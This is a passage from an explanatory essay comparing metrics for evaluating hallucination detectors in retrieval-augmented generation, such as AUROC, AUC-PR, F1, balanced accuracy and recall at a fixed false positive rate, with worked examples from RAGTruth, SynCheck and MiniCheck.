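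Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) found the same problem across computational biology. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, they tested ten programs used, by their estimate, in more than 3,000 published studies. For one cell-type classifier with only yes-or-no outputs, the programs returned six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In another test, one team ranked first of 13 under some calculation methods and last under others. Most of the programs agreed on AUROC. The researchers advise against joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines and ask authors to name the software, its version and the method. *Precrec*, which introduces a program for drawing ROC and precision-recall curves, also criticizes precision-recall software for neglecting important details.

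The error changes the apparent ranking of Chen and colleagues' detectors on both RAGTruth's questions and TRIVIA+. The average precisions below are calculated from their published precision, recall and accuracy. The fine-tuned model gives graded scores, so its curve has many points close together and the choice of method should matter much less.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions, published | RAGTruth questions, average precision | TRIVIA+, published | TRIVIA+, average precision |
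|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.682 | 0.44 | 0.742 | 0.56 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.694 | 0.45 | 0.743 | 0.55 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.671 | 0.37 | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.688 | not available | 0.632 | not available |

On TRIVIA+, the plain judge leads the fine-tuned model by 0.11 in AUROC but trails it by about 0.08 in average precision. AUROC unfairly favours the judge, while average precision unfairly penalises it for not ranking the answers it flags. Precision and recall are more useful than the area under a curve for evaluating a yes-or-no detector, and the judge is better on both at the fine-tuned model's published threshold.

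### Mixing answers from several generators

Pooling answers from several models can raise an AUROC without any ability to find errors. Niu and colleagues published how many of each model's 989 question-answering responses contain an error:

| Model | With an error | Without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 510 | 479 |
| Llama 2 13B | 399 | 590 |
| Mistral 7B | 378 | 611 |
| Llama 2 70B | 320 | 669 |
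| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 914 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 941 |

Suppose a program ignores the text and gives every response a score based only on which model wrote it, in the order of the table. The 1,730 responses with errors and the 4,204 without form 7.27 million pairs. The program puts 4.77 million of them in the right order and ties on 1.04 million, so its AUROC is

(4.77 + ½ × 1.04) / 7.27 = 0.73.

Only 14% of the pairs compare two responses by the same model. Even if the program ranked each model's own responses perfectly, while still putting all of Llama 2 7B's responses above all of Llama 2 13B's and so on, its AUROC would rise only to 0.80. The pooled score is therefore a poor measure of whether a detector can find the bad answers from a particular model, which is what anyone running a system built on that model needs it to do.

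Shen warns of the opposite effect, that pooling can hide a useful signal if high scores suggest faithful answers for some models and unfaithful answers for others. A classifier based on how closely answers match the retrieved passages had a pooled AUROC of 0.556 on RAGTruth questions. Reversing the scores for the GPT models and Mistral, whose unfaithful answers tended to match the passages more closely, raised the pooled AUROC to 0.669.

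That increase is probably another effect of pooling. The signal's AUROC was only 0.524 within the Llama answers and 0.509 within the others. Reversing the second group's scores would lower its AUROC to 0.491, so the improvement must come from comparisons between the two groups. Reversal can separate the groups' scores, which can raise the pooled AUROC because the Llama models make far more errors. At the error rates Shen gives for the whole question-answering set, a program that scored each answer only by which group wrote it would reach an AUROC of about 0.64. Shen is right to advise reporting each model separately, but these numbers are better evidence of inflation than of a hidden signal.

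Wu and colleagues report results for Llama and Mistral separately. Pooling the two models would have affected their tasks unevenly. Knowing only which model wrote a sentence would give an AUROC of 0.52 on the question-answering sentences, where the models' error rates are similar, but 0.61 on the F-100 biographies.

Scoring each model separately requires enough errors from each one, and these become harder to find as models improve. A compromise is to average the models' separate AUROCs, giving more weight to models with more pairs. This uses all the answers but never compares answers from different models.

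### AUROC or AUC-PR?

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall plots when one class is rare. They found that readers can easily misread an ROC plot on such data, because a low false positive rate looks reassuring even if most flags are wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, shows the problem directly. Under the equal-spread assumption, SynCheck's AUROC of 0.833 on the question-answering sentences corresponds to an AUC-PR of about 0.41, against a chance level of 0.09.

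AUC-PR can also differ between detectors with the same AUROC. In the table of spreads above, it would be about 0.64 for the detector whose unfaithful scores spread twice as widely and 0.23 for the one whose unfaithful scores spread half as widely. The first is much better for a user who checks only the most suspect sentences.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUC-PR is generally better for rare classes. They show that the two measures differ in how they weight mistakes:

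AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)],

where each average E sets the threshold t at the score of a random unfaithful item, and π is the base rate. AUC-PR divides each false positive rate by the share of all items above the threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there count for more.

If the two unfaithful sentences in a set of 20 are ranked second and eleventh, the AUROC is 0.72 and the average precision is 0.34. Moving either one up a place raises the AUROC to 0.75. Average precision rises to 0.59 if the second-ranked sentence moves to first, but only to 0.35 if the eleventh-ranked sentence moves to tenth. Which improvement is more valuable depends on what the user does with the ranking, not on how rare errors are.

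McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for general comparisons where nobody has decided how much each kind of mistake matters, and for uses where a missed case is especially harmful. They recommend AUC-PR where false alarms are harmful and only the highest-ranked items get attention. A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the general claim for AUC-PR. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

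They also prove that when a calibrated detector is applied to two groups with very different base rates, the single correction that most improves AUC-PR tends to lie in the group with more positives. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUC-PR could lower the AUROC for the group with the 1% rate. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the base rates were close, but the effect grew with the gap between them. A developer who tuned a detector by AUC-PR on pooled RAGTruth answers might therefore improve it mainly on Llama 2 7B's answers rather than GPT-4's.

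Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. Saito and Rehmsmeier want to know how well a finished classifier will perform in use. McDermott and colleagues mainly want to choose between classifiers before the use is known, and they accept that a high AUROC can give a misleading impression of performance. Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) defend AUROC in a similar spirit in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. They argue that many of the complaints against it apply to any single measure, and that it is useful but shouldn't be the only measure.

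For sentence-level faithfulness, AUC-PR is a better summary than AUROC if people will review a short list of flagged sentences. AUROC is easier to compare across the six SynCheck tasks because its chance level is always 0.5, while the tasks' base rates range from 8% to 46%. Wu and colleagues chose AUROC because many detectors produce graded scores, and they did not report precision alongside it.

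### Measures that need a threshold

**F1 at a tuned threshold** combines precision and recall, so false alarms lower it directly. But it also depends on the base rate, and tuning can pick a threshold that nobody would use. Chen and colleagues tuned SelfCheckGPT for F1 on RAGTruth's questions. The version with a small GPT-4 model flagged about 80% of the answers. Its F1 was 0.342, barely above the 0.31 from flagging everything. They tuned on the test set because its base rate differed from that of the validation set. They acknowledge that this may make the scores optimistic. A real user could not tune on the test set.

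LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark released with *MiniCheck*, uses **balanced accuracy**. The benchmark combines ten human-labelled datasets of summaries, answers to search questions, other machine-written claims and statements from Wikipedia. Nine contain machine-written text, and none contains deliberately inserted errors. Each claim, usually a sentence, counts as supported if at least one of its documents supports it. Claims that contradict the documents share one label with claims that have no basis in them, partly because contradictions are rare in these datasets.

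The MiniCheck paper normally sets the threshold at 0.5 for every detector. This allows a fair comparison between yes-or-no judges and graded checkers, which AUROC doesn't. However, a checker that ranks sentences well can lose points because 0.5 is the wrong cut-off for its scores, as happened to several detectors in Opitz's study.

Balanced accuracy also ignores how rare errors are. On the SynCheck question-answering sentences, missing one unfaithful sentence lowers it as much as ten false alarms do, because there are about ten times as many faithful sentences. The best threshold for one measure can therefore be a poor choice for another. Under the equal-spread assumption, SynCheck would have these results:

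| Threshold chosen to maximise | Sentences flagged | Unfaithful sentences caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 427 | 102 | 24% |
| F1 | 171 | 65 | 38% |

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* proposes another measure that needs a threshold, the correlation between a detector's verdicts and the true labels, on the grounds that AUROC gives no information about precision. MCC falls when most flags are wrong. At the 20% false positive rate in the first example, it would be 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is harder to interpret than a precision of 26%.

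**Recall at a fixed false positive rate** is the measure closest to how a user would set up a detector. The user chooses what share of faithful sentences the system may flag, for example 5%, and sees what share of errors it catches. Like AUROC, this measure doesn't change with the base rate of errors, and anyone who knows the base rate in their own texts can calculate precision from it. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a related measure, ROC₅₀, which counts the true positives a detector finds before its fiftieth false positive.

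These measures use only a small part of the ranking, so they need large test sets with reliable labels. At a 1% false positive rate, the threshold depends on 13 faithful sentences in Llama's question-answering set, and on one or two of the about 180 in Mistral's F-100 set. If the automatic labelling had missed an error in one of these sentences, a correct flag would count as a false alarm and could shift the threshold. A yes-or-no judge can't be evaluated this way unless its false positive rate happens to match the chosen one. Chen and colleagues' judge had a rate of 20.5% on RAGTruth, and lowering it would require a different prompt or a graded score.
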